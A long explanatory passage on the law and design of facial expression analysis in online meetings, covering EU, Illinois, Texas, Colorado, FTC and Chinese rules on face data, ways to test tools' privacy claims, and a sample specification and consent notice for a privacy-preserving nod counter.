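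Even a version that told Ben he looked bored might be legal. The European Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results have no effect on the working relationship. But the software would then be an emotion recognition system, so from December 2027 its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements, even though it never sees Ben's face. If Ben's manager asked to see the results at his annual review, the exception would no longer apply.

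### A paid volunteer in a usability study

Suppose Ruth lives in the EU and receives €40 for her hour of testing the shopping website. The researcher wants software to mark the moments when she is frustrated.

This would be illegal if Ruth's session counts as work. The Commission's definition of a workplace covers spaces where people do tasks assigned by their employer or an organisation they are affiliated to, whatever their status, including contractors and volunteers. Ruth is doing assigned tasks for money. But the ban is meant to protect people in a weak position, and Ruth can close the page and lose only €40. She may also be too loosely connected to the researcher to be "affiliated". In some ways she is more like a customer, whose emotions a company may analyse.

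The guidelines do not mention usability studies, so lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether one counts as a workplace setting. If a company tests internal software on its own employees, the setting is clearly a workplace.

If Ruth's session is not part of her work, the researcher may use emotion recognition but must tell her before it starts. The high-risk requirements apply from December 2027. Both rules hold even if the software runs on Ruth's laptop.

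The researcher can avoid the question of whether the software recognises emotions by having it report only an observation, such as "brow lowered at the checkout page", and then asking Ruth what happened. Her answer is better evidence than an emotion label. Under the EDPB's reading of the ePrivacy rule, sending the observation to the researcher still requires Ruth's consent, but she is much freer to refuse than an employee. If the researcher also keeps the full video, local analysis does little for data minimisation, because the most revealing data still leaves Ruth's laptop.

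## How do American and Chinese rules treat face data kept on the device?

In Illinois, a company that leaves face data on the user's own device can sometimes avoid the state's biometric privacy law altogether. This mainly benefits providers, and judges still disagree about when a company controls data on someone else's phone. European law offers no comparable advantage for local processing. China regulates face recognition more directly, by making storage on the device the default.

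### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) defines a *biometric identifier* as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry" (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/10*). Photographs do not count. The act also covers *biometric information*, meaning anything based on such an identifier and used to identify an individual.

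Before collecting either kind of data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. A company that possesses the data must also publish a schedule for deleting it. An employer may make the release a condition of the job, so European doubts about whether employees can consent freely matter much less in Illinois.

People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. Yew and Xiang (2022) observe in *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* that this right to sue helps explain why American litigation over face analysis centres on Illinois. Some companies have withdrawn features there, and Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog in the state.

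In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the fast-food chain White Castle could violate the act every time an employee scanned a fingerprint, not only the first time. The legislature amended the act in August 2024, so a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now owes damages only once. If a tool unlawfully scanned an employee's face in 50 meetings, a negligence claim would fall from $50,000 to $1,000. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for consent.

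Courts have disagreed about whether the limit applies to older cases. *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit* (Maatman, Schaller and Garippo, 2025) describes a judge who ruled that it did not and then allowed an appeal. The dispute does not affect a tool launched today.

The sums can still be very large. People suing Apple over its Photos app have estimated that their case could include 6.5 million people, according to the radio station Cities 92.9. At one violation each, the total would be $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion.

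### Does measuring an expression count as a scan of face geometry?

A *face template* is a set of numbers that software uses to tell one person's face from another's. Yew and Xiang explain that landmarks generally identify people less well than templates do, and that a landmark model may locate as few as five points or more than 90. They found that courts had nevertheless treated landmarks and templates alike. The term "face geometry" arguably fits landmarks better, because landmarks are coordinates on a face.

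TikTok used landmarks to place filters and stickers on users' faces and to estimate demographic characteristics. When users sued, the company argued that the landmarks were anonymous. It then settled for $92 million, so no court ruled on the argument.

Yew and Xiang identify two further mismatches between the act and the technology. The first is that the act protects a type of data regardless of its use, so virtual lipstick and a police face search start from the same rule. The second arises because the act excludes photographs. Researchers who wanted to blur the faces in ImageNet, a large collection of pictures, first had to find them with Amazon's face detector, which locates the eyes, nose and mouth. Read strictly, the act could require consent for that step, although it does not limit publishing the same pictures unblurred. A usability researcher could keep a photograph of Ruth's frown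 without triggering the act, but might need a written release to measure her brow, even if they then deleted the picture.

Since 2022, courts have paid more attention to whether a scan can identify anyone. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in a case against Meta that the act does not cover scans that cannot identify a person. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* explains that finding a face in a photo, or predicting the person's age or gender, was not enough for the act to apply. A month later, a federal court in Chicago adopted the same reading in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2024, reproduced by FindLaw). The court acknowledged that other judges in its district had recently ruled the opposite way, because the act lists scans of face geometry without requiring that they can identify someone.

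If courts adopt the narrower reading, much will depend on what else the company knows. The Samsung opinion describes a suit against the pharmacy chain CVS. A judge first dismissed it because nothing connected customers' face scans with their identities, but let the case continue after the customers added that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal before the scan. An online meeting resembles the second version, since participants' names are usually on screen. A plaintiff's lawyer could also cite the experiment that often matched unnamed expression data to the right speaker. The provider could reply that it has neither the software nor the named recordings needed for such a match.

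A count of three nods carries much less legal risk than the facial landmarks used to produce it, even if the software deletes those landmarks within milliseconds. The count isn't a scan, and it would be biometric information only if someone used it to identify a person.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, has not settled the question. In its August 2026 Samsung ruling, it assumed without deciding that the act covers face templates. A month earlier, it had revived a suit over an eyewear company's virtual try-on tool, but that appeal depended on an exemption for health care data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*. A provider of expression analysis therefore cannot safely assume that landmarks fall outside the law.

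### Who possesses data on a phone?

The act applies to a company that "possesses" or "collects" biometric data. When the data never leaves the user's phone, the company can argue that it does neither.

Apple lost an early version of this argument in 2021, in *Hazlitt v. Apple Inc*. The complaint concerned the Photos app, which groups pictures of the same person using a template that the complaint calls a faceprint. It alleged that the faceprints were stored in a database on each device, and that users could not delete them or switch the feature off. Judge Rosenstengel, who had to take the allegations as true at that stage, held that they could amount to possession because Apple decided what the app collected and how long it kept the data.

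The plaintiffs also argued that local storage is dangerous because a phone's memory can outlast its owner, so someone might recover faceprints from a discarded device years later.

The Illinois Appellate Court took a different view in *Barnett v. Apple* in 2022. The case was about Touch ID and Face ID, which unlock a device with a fingerprint or a face. The device stored a mathematical version of the fingerprint or face, and nobody alleged that Apple kept a copy on its servers. The court held that possession means control, and that the user had control because she chose to use the feature and could delete the data. It rejected the argument that Apple possessed whatever its software collected, saying that this "equates the product with the company".

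Samsung's Gallery app combined features of both cases. It made face templates from users' pictures and kept them on the phone, as Face ID did, but users could not turn this off. The Chicago judge dismissed the case in 2024, holding that users' inability to turn it off made no difference. Samsung controlled the software, but nothing in the complaint showed that it controlled the templates. Users had been able to back up photos to Samsung's cloud until September 2021, but the plaintiffs did not allege that the templates were backed up too.

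The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on August 7, 2026. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (FindLaw, 2026), the judges held that "possess", "collect", "capture" and "obtain" all require some control over the data. They compared the app to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face onto paper. The company that made the prism does not end up with the artist's portfolio of faces. The judges expressly preferred the reasoning in *Barnett* to the 2021 ruling against Apple.

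The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a prism does not measure every face automatically or receive software updates that change what it measures. The judges admitted that the comparison might stretch the act too far. They relied on the fact that no one had alleged that Samsung could access, modify or use the templates, so a provider that can read results remotely gains little from the ruling. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) that the decision runs against a trend of broad readings. The Illinois Supreme Court could still choose a broader reading, because a federal court can only predict how it would interpret a state law.

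### Encrypted copies on a server

The case against Apple has continued under a new name and with new evidence. After both sides exchanged documents, the plaintiffs alleged that face data also reached Apple's servers. Rosenstengel certified three classes of users in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). The Seventh Circuit then refused to hear Apple's appeal, as Young (2026) reports in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*.

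At a hearing in August, Apple argued that it had never controlled the data because end-to-end encryption protected it, MLex reports. Rosenstengel rejected this argument on September 30. She considered Apple's ability to lock, move or delete the copies on its servers enough for control, even if Apple could not read them, Rijo (2026) explains in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*. Nobody disputed that Apple had neither published a deletion policy for the feature nor obtained written consent.

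Three questions would remain for trial: whether Apple controls the faceprints on users' devices, whether these count as scans of face geometry, and whether they can identify anyone. Apple won only on cropped pictures of faces. That win removed one of the three classes and may reduce the potential damages.

| Case | Where the face data was | Who controlled it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hazlitt v. Apple*, 2021 | On the device, according to the complaint | Possibly Apple, since users could not delete it | The case continued |
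| *Barnett v. Apple*, 2022 | On the device | The user | Dismissed |
| *G.T. v. Samsung*, 2024 and 2026 | On the device | Not Samsung, on the facts alleged | Dismissed, and upheld on appeal |
| *Doe v. Apple*, 2026, the renamed *Hazlitt* case | On the device, with encrypted copies on servers | Apple, for the server copies; undecided for the device | The case continues |

The September ruling matters for any tool that synchronises its records. A coaching app might keep a year of landmarks on the user's phone, with an encrypted backup in case the phone is lost. On Rosenstengel's reasoning, the provider could control that backup even though the user would see it as private storage. The provider would then need written consent if the act covers landmarks. Backing up only the nod counts would carry much less risk.

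*Apple Face ID Lawsuit Claims Secret Eye Scans in Illinois* (Levine, 2026) describes a new suit over the feature that checks whether someone is looking at the phone before it unlocks. The complaint alleges that this check scans irises and retinas without consent. The allegations are unproven, and *Barnett* and the Samsung ruling will make the case hard to win unless the plaintiffs can show that Apple controls the scans.

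### The host may become the collector

The Samsung ruling protects companies that supply a tool. The 2024 opinion cites a case in which a court dismissed a claim against a camera manufacturer because the manufacturer had no access to the footage or data, which another company used. That reasoning did not protect the company using the camera.

If an employer in Chicago installed a nod counter on its staff's laptops, the tool's provider would probably be safe from liability because it receives no face data. The employer, however, chose the tool, owns the laptops and reads the results. The Seventh Circuit placed Samsung's app far from the act's "heartland", and the court's examples of typical cases included employers that scanned workers' fingerprints or hands. A nod counter imposed on employees looks more like those cases than like a personal photo album. The employer could argue that it never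 controlled the facial landmarks because they were discarded immediately, but with 400 employees it would risk between $400,000 and $2 million by not collecting their electronic signatures.

A host who works alone may face the same problem, because the act applies to individuals as well as companies. If a host's own laptop measures the faces of everyone in a call, the host might be responsible for getting their written consent. No ruling discussed here settles this.

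When the video goes to the provider's servers, the provider also risks liability. *Deyerler v. HireVue*, a case over recorded job interviews, was allowed to continue by a federal judge in Chicago in February 2024, and HireVue later settled it. HireVue could not use Samsung's defence because it received the applicants' recordings. The settlement did not resolve whether software that rates expressions without identifying anyone makes a scan covered by the law.

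Makers of meeting assistants have faced similar lawsuits over voice data. In December 2025, a meeting participant sued Fireflies.AI, whose software joins and transcribes calls, alleging that it had made a voiceprint of her although she had never signed up. Listeners are in much the same position when a presenter's tool analyses their faces.

Illinois also has a law about recorded interviews. Since 2020, an employer that uses AI to analyse applicants' videos must tell them beforehand, explain in general terms how the AI works and what characteristics it evaluates, and obtain their consent. The employer must delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asks. Because the law regulates the analysis of the interview, it applies whether or not the software measures face geometry.

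### Texas, Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures a record of face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, but penalties reach $25,000 per violation, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over face recognition in users' photos. Since January 2026, the law has exempted developing and offering AI systems, unless someone uses them to identify a specific individual. That should help a company that analyses expressions without ever recognising faces. The law has no general exception for data on the user's device, so the question of control could arise in Texas too.

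Colorado's biometric rules, in force since July 2025, apply to data that can be processed to identify someone uniquely. They cover behavioural patterns as well as facial geometry, so a long series of head angles might qualify even if nobody has tried to recognise the person, though a count of nods would not. Employers may require workers to consent for only a few purposes, such as entry to secure areas, recording working hours and safety. An employer that wants to measure attention in meetings would have to let workers refuse, whereas an employer in Illinois would not. Individuals cannot sue under the Colorado rules.

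The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a policy statement on biometric information in May 2023. It explains how the agency applies its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and creates no new consent requirement. Its definition of biometric information includes faces, fingerprints, and characteristic movements or gestures, such as gait and typing patterns. A video of a person nodding is covered even if the nod itself is not characteristic of that person. Data derived from the video is also covered if it could reasonably be used to identify the person.

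In its statement, the FTC treats false claims about the collection or use of biometric information as deceptive, and warns companies not to advertise accuracy they cannot support. A provider that promised to analyse faces "on your device" but uploaded frames would be an obvious target for enforcement. The FTC brought a comparable case against Zoom in 2020, alleging that the company had falsely promised end-to-end encryption, and Zoom settled.

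A company that says nothing can also be at risk, because the statement lists secret or unexpected collection as a possible unfair practice. But a company that uploads video and accurately discloses this faces much less risk from the FTC. The statement therefore does more to encourage honest claims about local processing than to encourage local processing itself.

### China's rule on keeping faces in the device

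China comes closest to requiring local storage. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued measures on facial recognition that took effect on June 1, 2025. Article 8 requires companies to store face information inside the recognition device and forbids them to send it over the internet, unless a law or regulation provides otherwise or the person gives separate consent. *Separate consent* means agreement to this particular use, so accepting general terms of service is not enough.

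The "device" is the terminal that recognises people, which may be an employer's door scanner or someone's own phone. A scanner that stores the faces of 500 employees can satisfy the rule even though none of the employees controls it, so the rule does little to protect people from the terminal's owner.

The measures define facial recognition technology as the use of face information to identify an individual. They therefore appear not to cover software that reports a smile or a nod without recognising anyone, even if it takes participants' names from the meeting's guest list. If the software used faces to work out which of several people in a conference room had nodded, the measures would apply, and the provider would need separate consent or a legal exception to send the face information to its cloud. The measures also exempt research and the training of algorithms.

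Expression analysis still has to comply with China's Personal Information Protection Law, which has applied since 2021. The law requires separate consent and an impact assessment for *sensitive* information, which includes biometric data, health data and anything else whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or safety. An emotion score in an employee's file could qualify, a label such as "depressed" almost certainly would, and a count of nods probably would not. The law does not require any of this data to stay on the device.

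## How should a tool be designed, and how can its privacy claims be checked?

A developer can give a presenter useful audience feedback without uploading anyone's video or revealing who reacted. Each choice that makes this possible requires the host to give up something, such as detail, convenience or the chance to look back at old data.

### Would a reaction button do?

The least intrusive design doesn't use the camera. Most meeting software already lets listeners send a thumbs-up, so they decide when to react and what to reveal. Park, Tang and Chevalier (2026) note in *FaceValue* that such symbols are less ambiguous than faces but also less rich. The lost detail hardly matters when a host asks whether everyone can hear, but in a difficult discussion, a row of thumbs-up symbols may leave the speaker unsure what people have accepted. Listeners also have to remember to press the button, and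 someone absorbed in an argument may only nod.

Deliberate gestures fall somewhere between a button and continuous analysis. OpenVidu's *Control your video calls with hand gestures* presents a demonstration in which an open palm raises the user's hand in the meeting and a closed fist turns the camera off. The model runs in the browser and reacts only if the user holds the gesture for 650 milliseconds, which prevents most accidents. (The same delay would not work for nods, since a typical one lasts about half a second.)

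In the demonstration, turning the camera off with a fist also left the model unable to detect the second fist meant to turn it back on. OpenVidu solved this by giving the model a separate, hidden webcam feed, so the software keeps analyzing video after the picture has disappeared from the call. People who turn their camera off expect all analysis to stop, and a keyboard shortcut would have made the hidden feed unnecessary.

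### Which signals, and where?

A developer who decides that analysis is worthwhile should start from the host's question and choose the smallest signal needed to answer it. Pitch and yaw are enough to count nods. Expression labels, age estimates and eye tracking can stay switched off, even if the library includes them. The drawback is that the host cannot go back to past meetings and measure something new.

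Measuring the head, detecting the nod and adding up the results can each run in a different place, so the developer has to decide where to run each step. The listener's own device is usually fast enough for the measuring. OpenVidu's hand-gesture model took about 9 milliseconds per frame on a laptop with basic integrated graphics and 35 milliseconds on the processor alone, both well within the 83 milliseconds available at 12 frames per second. Local processing also saves the provider the cost of servers, but someone has to support listeners' older laptops, and listeners may have to install a program shortly before a meeting.

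### Who should see the result?

The safest person to receive facial data is the one whose face the software measures. Park and colleagues built *FaceValue*, a Mac program that shows people how others might read their expressions. Users place its window, which displays their own picture, over the self-view in Zoom or another meeting program. A smile puts a green band around the head, and a frown puts a yellow one. Nodding adds lines above and below the face, and a sudden change from a positive to a negative expression makes the picture flash red. Nobody else in the meeting sees the feedback. All the processing ran on participants' own computers, and the program kept no log.

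Thirteen people in Canada each used the program in five of their own meetings over one to three weeks, and wrote a diary entry after each meeting. Ten said they looked at themselves more often than usual, and ten said they paid closer attention to what their face might convey. One participant noticed looking confused while thinking hard, and found that this helped with asking for an explanation. Seven found the program especially helpful when a meeting had high stakes or a clear task, such as an interview. Eleven preferred it to an ordinary self-view or no self-view.

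Ten participants reported no privacy problems. One had worried at first but said "the local setup alleviated a lot of that". Another would have had doubts if the others in the call had received the same view. Three could imagine risks if someone shared the overlays by accident or if meeting organisers could access the data.

This is encouraging evidence for private, local feedback, but every participant's feedback was both private and local, so the study cannot show whether they would have minded a cloud server that returned the overlays only to them. People who strongly object to software reading their faces were also unlikely to volunteer. Eight of the 13 participants were students, and most of the others were researchers. Only the participants reported improvements in communication, because Park and colleagues did not ask the other people in the meetings.

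Private feedback also has drawbacks. Four participants found it tiring or mentally demanding. Park and colleagues warn that it could push autistic people to imitate typical expressions and make some users reluctant to attend meetings without it. They suggest offering it as an occasional training aid.

Feedback that only the listener sees is useless to the presenter, so the developer has to send the presenter some feedback and should make sure it goes no further. An export button that lets the presenter forward results to a manager completely changes the tool's privacy, even though it may be quick to program.

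### Labels, individuals and totals

*FaceValue* classifies expressions with words such as "angry" but shows the user only a colour or a comic-book symbol, such as a popping vein. Park and colleagues chose vague symbols so that users would reflect on their expression instead of accepting the software's label. The vagueness also made mistakes easier to tolerate, and eight participants found the detection predictable enough to use.

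The vagueness also caused mistakes. One participant took a yellow outline to mean "neutral" and tried to look more positive, although the designers had used yellow for anger and fear. Another said the program treated thinking as a negative emotion, and a third could see no pattern. Three did not know how to respond to what they saw. Software that hides the word "angry" probably still meets the EU's definition of emotion recognition, because the model still infers the emotion.

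A plain observation such as "nodded twice" avoids both problems because users know what it means and can tell when it is wrong. According to Park and colleagues, people who used Novecs, the earlier tool that reports individual behaviours, tended to respond narrowly, for example by deciding to nod more. That drawback is acceptable in a meeting tool, but less so in a coaching app.

If the host needs to know how the audience as a whole is reacting, the tool can show a total, such as "12 of 30 listeners nodded". *AffectiveSpotlight* also avoided labels, but it showed the presenter one listener's face, which exposes that person much more than a total would. With only a total, however, the presenter can't pick out a puzzled listener and ask what is wrong. The tool also has to withhold totals for very small groups.

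### What should the tool keep?

A live nod counter can delete each frame as soon as it has measured the head's angles, and delete the angles a few seconds later. It can delete the nod totals when the meeting ends. A presenter who wants to compare two talks could keep the totals for a few weeks without keeping the angles.

A tool that keeps no data is harder to evaluate. *FaceValue* kept no log, so Park and colleagues could not check how often the overlays appeared, whether they were right, or whether people changed their expressions afterwards. They suggest that future studies collect more data under controlled conditions. A provider could do the same with a small group of paid, consenting volunteers instead of quietly recording all its customers.

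### What happens when one participant refuses?

When one person refuses, it is usually better for the tool to leave that person out and carry on than to switch off for everyone, provided that neither the host nor the other participants can see who has opted out. Switching off for everyone also respects the refusal, but the host then learns that someone has blocked the analysis, and colleagues may try to guess who.

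How easily a tool can leave out someone who refuses analysis depends on where the software runs. If each listener's device measures only its own user, the software can stay off on that person's device. If the host's laptop analyses the incoming video, the software has to find and skip that person's picture every time the layout changes. It is harder still when several colleagues share a conference room webcam and one of them refuses. The software could recognise that person's face to ignore it, but this would be more intrusive than counting nods. The simplest solution is not to analyse video from shared cameras.

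When some listeners refuse to take part, the host gets a less representative result. Suppose 30 of 40 listeners take part and nod twice a minute on average, while the other ten nod only once every two minutes. The true average is (30 × 2 + 10 × 0.5) / 40, or about 1.6 nods a minute, but the tool reports 2. The people who refuse may be the least enthusiastic, so a good display shows how many took part and does not present the result as the view of the whole audience.

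People cannot hide a refusal in a job interview or a research session with one participant, so the host needs to offer an equally good alternative, such as the same interview without the analysis, or full payment for a volunteer who keeps the camera off.

### What do Apple and Meta allow?

Developers who use a large company's face-tracking software must also follow that company's rules. Apple's *Developer Program License Agreement* defines "Face Data" to include landmarks and face meshes from ARKit, data obtained through the ordinary camera software, and information from photos that users upload. Meta's *Developer Data Use Policy* (2026) covers the data apps receive from its headsets, including headset position and "abstracted" facial expressions, which are numbers describing how the face moves.

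| Issue | Apple's rules for face data | Meta's rules for headset data |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | A function directly relevant to the app, with clear consent beforehand | Mainly running and improving the app for the person the data came from |
| Sending data off the device | Only with clear consent to the transfer, and for a specific function | Allowed for permitted uses, with extra conditions for sharing |
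| Advertising | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Identifying people | Developers may not identify anonymous users or use the data to log people in | Developers may not work out who someone is, for example with facial recognition |
| Profiles | Developers may not build a user profile | Developers may not use profiles to disadvantage people because of race, disability and similar traits |

Local processing makes an app simpler to approve, but Apple requires consent even if the data stays on the phone. The ban on profiles would probably rule out an app that keeps a record of how often each employee smiles. Meta's rules are also hard to reconcile with employee scoring, because the permitted uses are supposed to serve the person who provided the data. However, people can expressly agree to share their data with another party, and an employee may find it hard to refuse.

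The rules protect the app's user better than other people on camera. If a host runs an app on the incoming video of a call, the host is the user, and Apple's rule on face data requires only the host's consent. Apple separately forbids developers from using the data to violate other people's rights and from designing apps that record people without their knowledge. A company whose tool runs only as a web page may never have signed Apple's agreement.

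Enforcement is another weakness. Meta promises to review apps at least once a year, but its right to audit a developer's computer systems covers a different category of data, which includes user names and profile pictures. Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025) tells headset users that the company does not control what other companies' apps do with their expressions, and advises them to give access only to apps they trust.

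### What exactly is the promise?

To check a tool's privacy claim, a tester needs it to specify which data leaves the device and which stays. "Your video never leaves the device" is too imprecise. It can be true even if the tool sends expression scores to a server every second, and it is false as worded in a video call, because the call itself sends the video.

The privacy claims in Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* are a good example because a tester can check each one. Discord, a chat service, says that its facial age check runs entirely on the user's device, that neither Discord nor its vendors receive the scan, and that Discord receives only the user's age group. MorphCast's *Why Client-Side Emotion AI Is Different for Privacy, and Matters* is vaguer about the data used to run the service, which "should be limited, aggregated, or anonymous where applicable". MorphCast does acknowledge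 that local processing still requires consent, and says that nobody should use its kind of software for hidden monitoring.

### Running the tool offline

The easiest test, which takes about five minutes, is to let the tool's model load, disconnect the computer from the internet, and then nod and smile at the camera. If the tool still reports the movements, it can analyse the video without a server. A tool that works only during calls can be tested this way only if the provider supplies a rehearsal mode.

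A tool that passes this test may still send data when it is online. It may also save its results and upload them when the connection returns, so the tester should check whether it sends anything after reconnecting.

A tool can also fail a privacy check for an innocent reason, because browser tools often fetch the model from an outside server the first time they run. OpenVidu explains that the standard sample code for MediaPipe, Google's toolkit, makes every participant's browser contact two outside services, one of them Google's cloud storage. These services receive file requests, not video, but they can see each participant's internet address. OpenVidu avoided this by copying the files to its own server.

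Users can also check the camera light. If it stays on after they turn the camera off in the meeting, as in OpenVidu's demonstration, some program is still receiving pictures, but the light doesn't show where those pictures go.

### Watching the network

Next, the tester can record what the tool sends while it is online. Even if the data is encrypted, the tester can see where it goes and how much is sent. The table shows how much data ten minutes of analysis would add, based on the sizes worked out earlier for 30 frames per second and an assumed 50 kB for a compressed photo.

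| Data sent | Extra traffic in ten minutes | Would the volume reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video | About 150 MB | Yes |
| Landmarks for every frame | 103 MB | Yes |
| Blendshapes for every frame | 3.7 MB | Probably |
| Head angles for every frame | 216 kB | Only if there is little other traffic |
| One photo of the face | 50 kB | Probably not |
| A count of nods | A few bytes | No |

Traffic volume can therefore rule out continuous video, but not an occasional photo or score. To find those, the tester has to read the contents of the traffic by sending it through a *proxy*, a program between the tool and the internet that decrypts what passes through. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) describes this method in a study of 2,611 Android apps. The researchers diverted only the traffic of the app under test, so that other programs could not confuse the results. They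 searched web addresses, cookies and message contents for known items such as email addresses, location and advertising identifiers.

This kind of search finds only what the tester knows to look for, and a face has no fixed identifier. One solution is to give the tool a prepared video instead of the webcam picture. The tester works out the video's head angles and landmarks beforehand, then searches the traffic for them. A developer could still hide the data by scrambling it before sending it, and some apps won't connect through a proxy.

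Similar tests have found a lot of undisclosed traffic. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) automatically explored 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Of the 247 that sent data over the network, 188 broke privacy rules at least once. The most common undisclosed items were device details, identifiers and usage information, which often went to advertising or analytics companies. The result shows that an app can keep its camera pictures on the device and still send several companies data about who is using it and when, but it does not mean that 188 apps uploaded faces.

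The researchers call their figure a lower bound, because an automatic test may not open every screen in the time available. For the same reason, the 77 apps that sent nothing during the test may still send data at other times. A tool might upload data only after an error, once a week, or when the host opens a particular report.

### Stored files and crash reports

Local tools can leave data on the computer. To find it, the tester lists the files in the program's folders and the browser's storage, uses the tool for ten minutes, then lists the files again and compares. New pictures or long tables of numbers contradict a promise to keep nothing. An encrypted file is harder to judge, but if it grows by 10 MB a minute, about the rate at which uncompressed landmarks would accumulate, the provider should explain what it contains. This test misses data that the program holds only in memory or writes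 and deletes between the two listings.

Crash reports need a separate test because developers often forget about them. When a program fails, it may send a record of its last moments to the company that made it. Meta's privacy notice for the Quest Pro headset explains that the headset analyses pictures of the face and then deletes them, but that crash logs sent to Meta's servers may contain recent expression data. They never contain the pictures. A promise about video would therefore remain true after a crash, while a promise that no facial data leaves the headset would not. (Meta's servers may also process expression data in normal use, for example to animate avatars when several people share one of its apps.)

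A tester can deliberately crash the program while nodding at the camera, then check the crash report for facial or gesture data before allowing the computer to send it. One report without such data is limited evidence, because a different fault may record different parts of memory.

### Permissions and licences

The permissions an app requests show what it could do. A nod counter needs the camera, but it has no obvious use for contacts, location or a recording of the screen. Permissions don't show whether the analysis is local or remote, because the app needs camera access either way. Comparing them with the privacy policy can show whether the provider has been candid. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, found that eight of 12 disclosed in their privacy policies every camera or microphone permission they had declared.

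Most tools also contain libraries from other companies, each with its own terms. In its *Terms & Privacy* for ML Kit, a toolkit for phone apps, Google promises that neither the input nor the results go to its servers. Its promise for MediaPipe covers only the input, so a developer who uses MediaPipe should also check the traffic for results. Both toolkits send Google usage data, so a provider that advertises "no data collection" may be wrong because of a library it did not write. Google makes developers responsible for obtaining users' informed consent to MediaPipe's usage data wherever the law requires it.

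Licences can also limit how developers check privacy claims. Google forbids developers who use ML Kit from reverse-engineering it, except where the law gives them that right. They can still watch its network traffic, but this is a weaker test than reading the code. Apple holds developers responsible for the behaviour of any third-party library in their app, which gives them a reason to be careful.

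### Repeating the tests

These results apply only to the version tested. In 2021, Google's terms for MediaPipe mentioned usage data, such as error codes and an identifier for each installation, only for Android apps. Someone who tested a browser tool then had no reason to expect this kind of traffic, and would have to test again to notice it now.

A provider can make the network and file tests easier to repeat by running them automatically before each release. It can also publish a digital fingerprint for every file, so that an outside tester can tell whether anything has changed. Fingerprints work better for an installed program than for a web page, which can deliver different code to each visitor. Publishing the source code also helps, especially if outsiders can build the program and get an identical copy.

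Even then, no test can prove that a tool will never send or store undisclosed data. A careful buyer might reasonably accept a tool that works offline, sends only the data its provider says it sends and leaves no unexpected files, if the provider has also signed a contract to keep it that way.

### A specification for a nod counter

Suppose a company holds a monthly online talk with about 40 people and wants to show presenters when listeners nod. The specification below is one reasonable design for that tool.

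| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Showing the presenter when listeners are nodding, never rating individual listeners |
| Alternative | A "following" button that counts the same as a nod |
| Signals | Pitch and yaw only, at 30 frames per second |
| Definition of a nod | At least two dips of one degree or more, with little sideways movement |
| Counting | At most one nod or button press per listener every 30 seconds |
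| Location | Detection on each listener's device, and secure aggregation on a server |
| Display | The total, for the presenter only, when at least ten devices take part |
| Storage | Pictures deleted after measurement, angles after five seconds, totals when the meeting ends |
| Default | Off, with each listener's choice hidden from the presenter and the employer |
| Shared cameras | No analysis if the picture contains more than one face |
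| Camera off | No analysis, and no hidden feed |
| Libraries | Fixed versions from the provider's own server, with no usage reports |
| Crash reports | No pictures, angles or nods |
| Checks before each release | Offline, network, file and crash tests, plus accuracy tests on different groups of people |

Requiring two dips of the head makes the tool miss about half of all nods, but it keeps the tool from counting a glance at the keyboard as a nod. The presenter mainly wants to know whether slide 12 got more nods than slide 11, so a consistent undercount does little harm.

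Counting each listener at most once per half-minute prevents one enthusiastic person from being counted as several. It also means each device sends only a 0 or a 1, disguised with the secret numbers described earlier. If a device drops out, the server discards the data from that half-minute and starts again with the remaining devices.

A very low or very high total can still reveal whether individuals nodded. If the display reads "0 of 30", the presenter knows that none of the 30 did. The tool should therefore show "fewer than 3" at the bottom of the scale and "nearly everyone" at the top. The server still stores the exact total, which is one reason to delete it after the meeting.

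The list of participating devices also needs protection. A dishonest server operator could add nine fake listeners to one real one, then subtract the nine fake answers from the total to learn the real answer. Each device should therefore check that the others belong to real participants in the meeting. Nine colleagues who pooled their own answers could work out a tenth person's answer in the same way, and the minimum group size would not stop them.

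### A sample notice

The notice should appear before the tool starts, with two buttons of equal size. This version matches the specification.

> **Would you like to share your nods?**
>
> Lena would like to know when people nod during her talk. If you agree, a program on this computer will use your camera to measure how your head moves. It does not look for emotions or work out who you are.
>
> The nod counter does not upload your video. Every 30 seconds, it sends a disguised "yes" or "no" to our server, which can read only the total for everyone taking part. Lena sees a result such as "12 of 30 listeners nodded or pressed the button". We delete the totals when the meeting ends.
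>
> The video call works as usual, so other people can still see you when your camera is on.
>
> You don't have to take part. Lena and your employer cannot see what you choose. Our server can tell that this computer is taking part, and we delete that record after the meeting too. You can stop at any time, but we cannot remove your answers from totals we have already shown. You can also leave the nod counter off and use the "following" button instead.
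>
> [Count my nods] [No thanks]

A link below the buttons would lead to the provider's name, contact details and the other information the law requires. If the tool used MediaPipe, the notice would also have to cover the usage data sent to Google.

Many people misunderstand privacy labels, so the provider should test the notice on a few people who have never seen the tool. It could ask them who will find out whether they nodded and what happens to their video. If several answer that Lena will see their own nods, the provider should rewrite the notice before anyone relies on it for consent.
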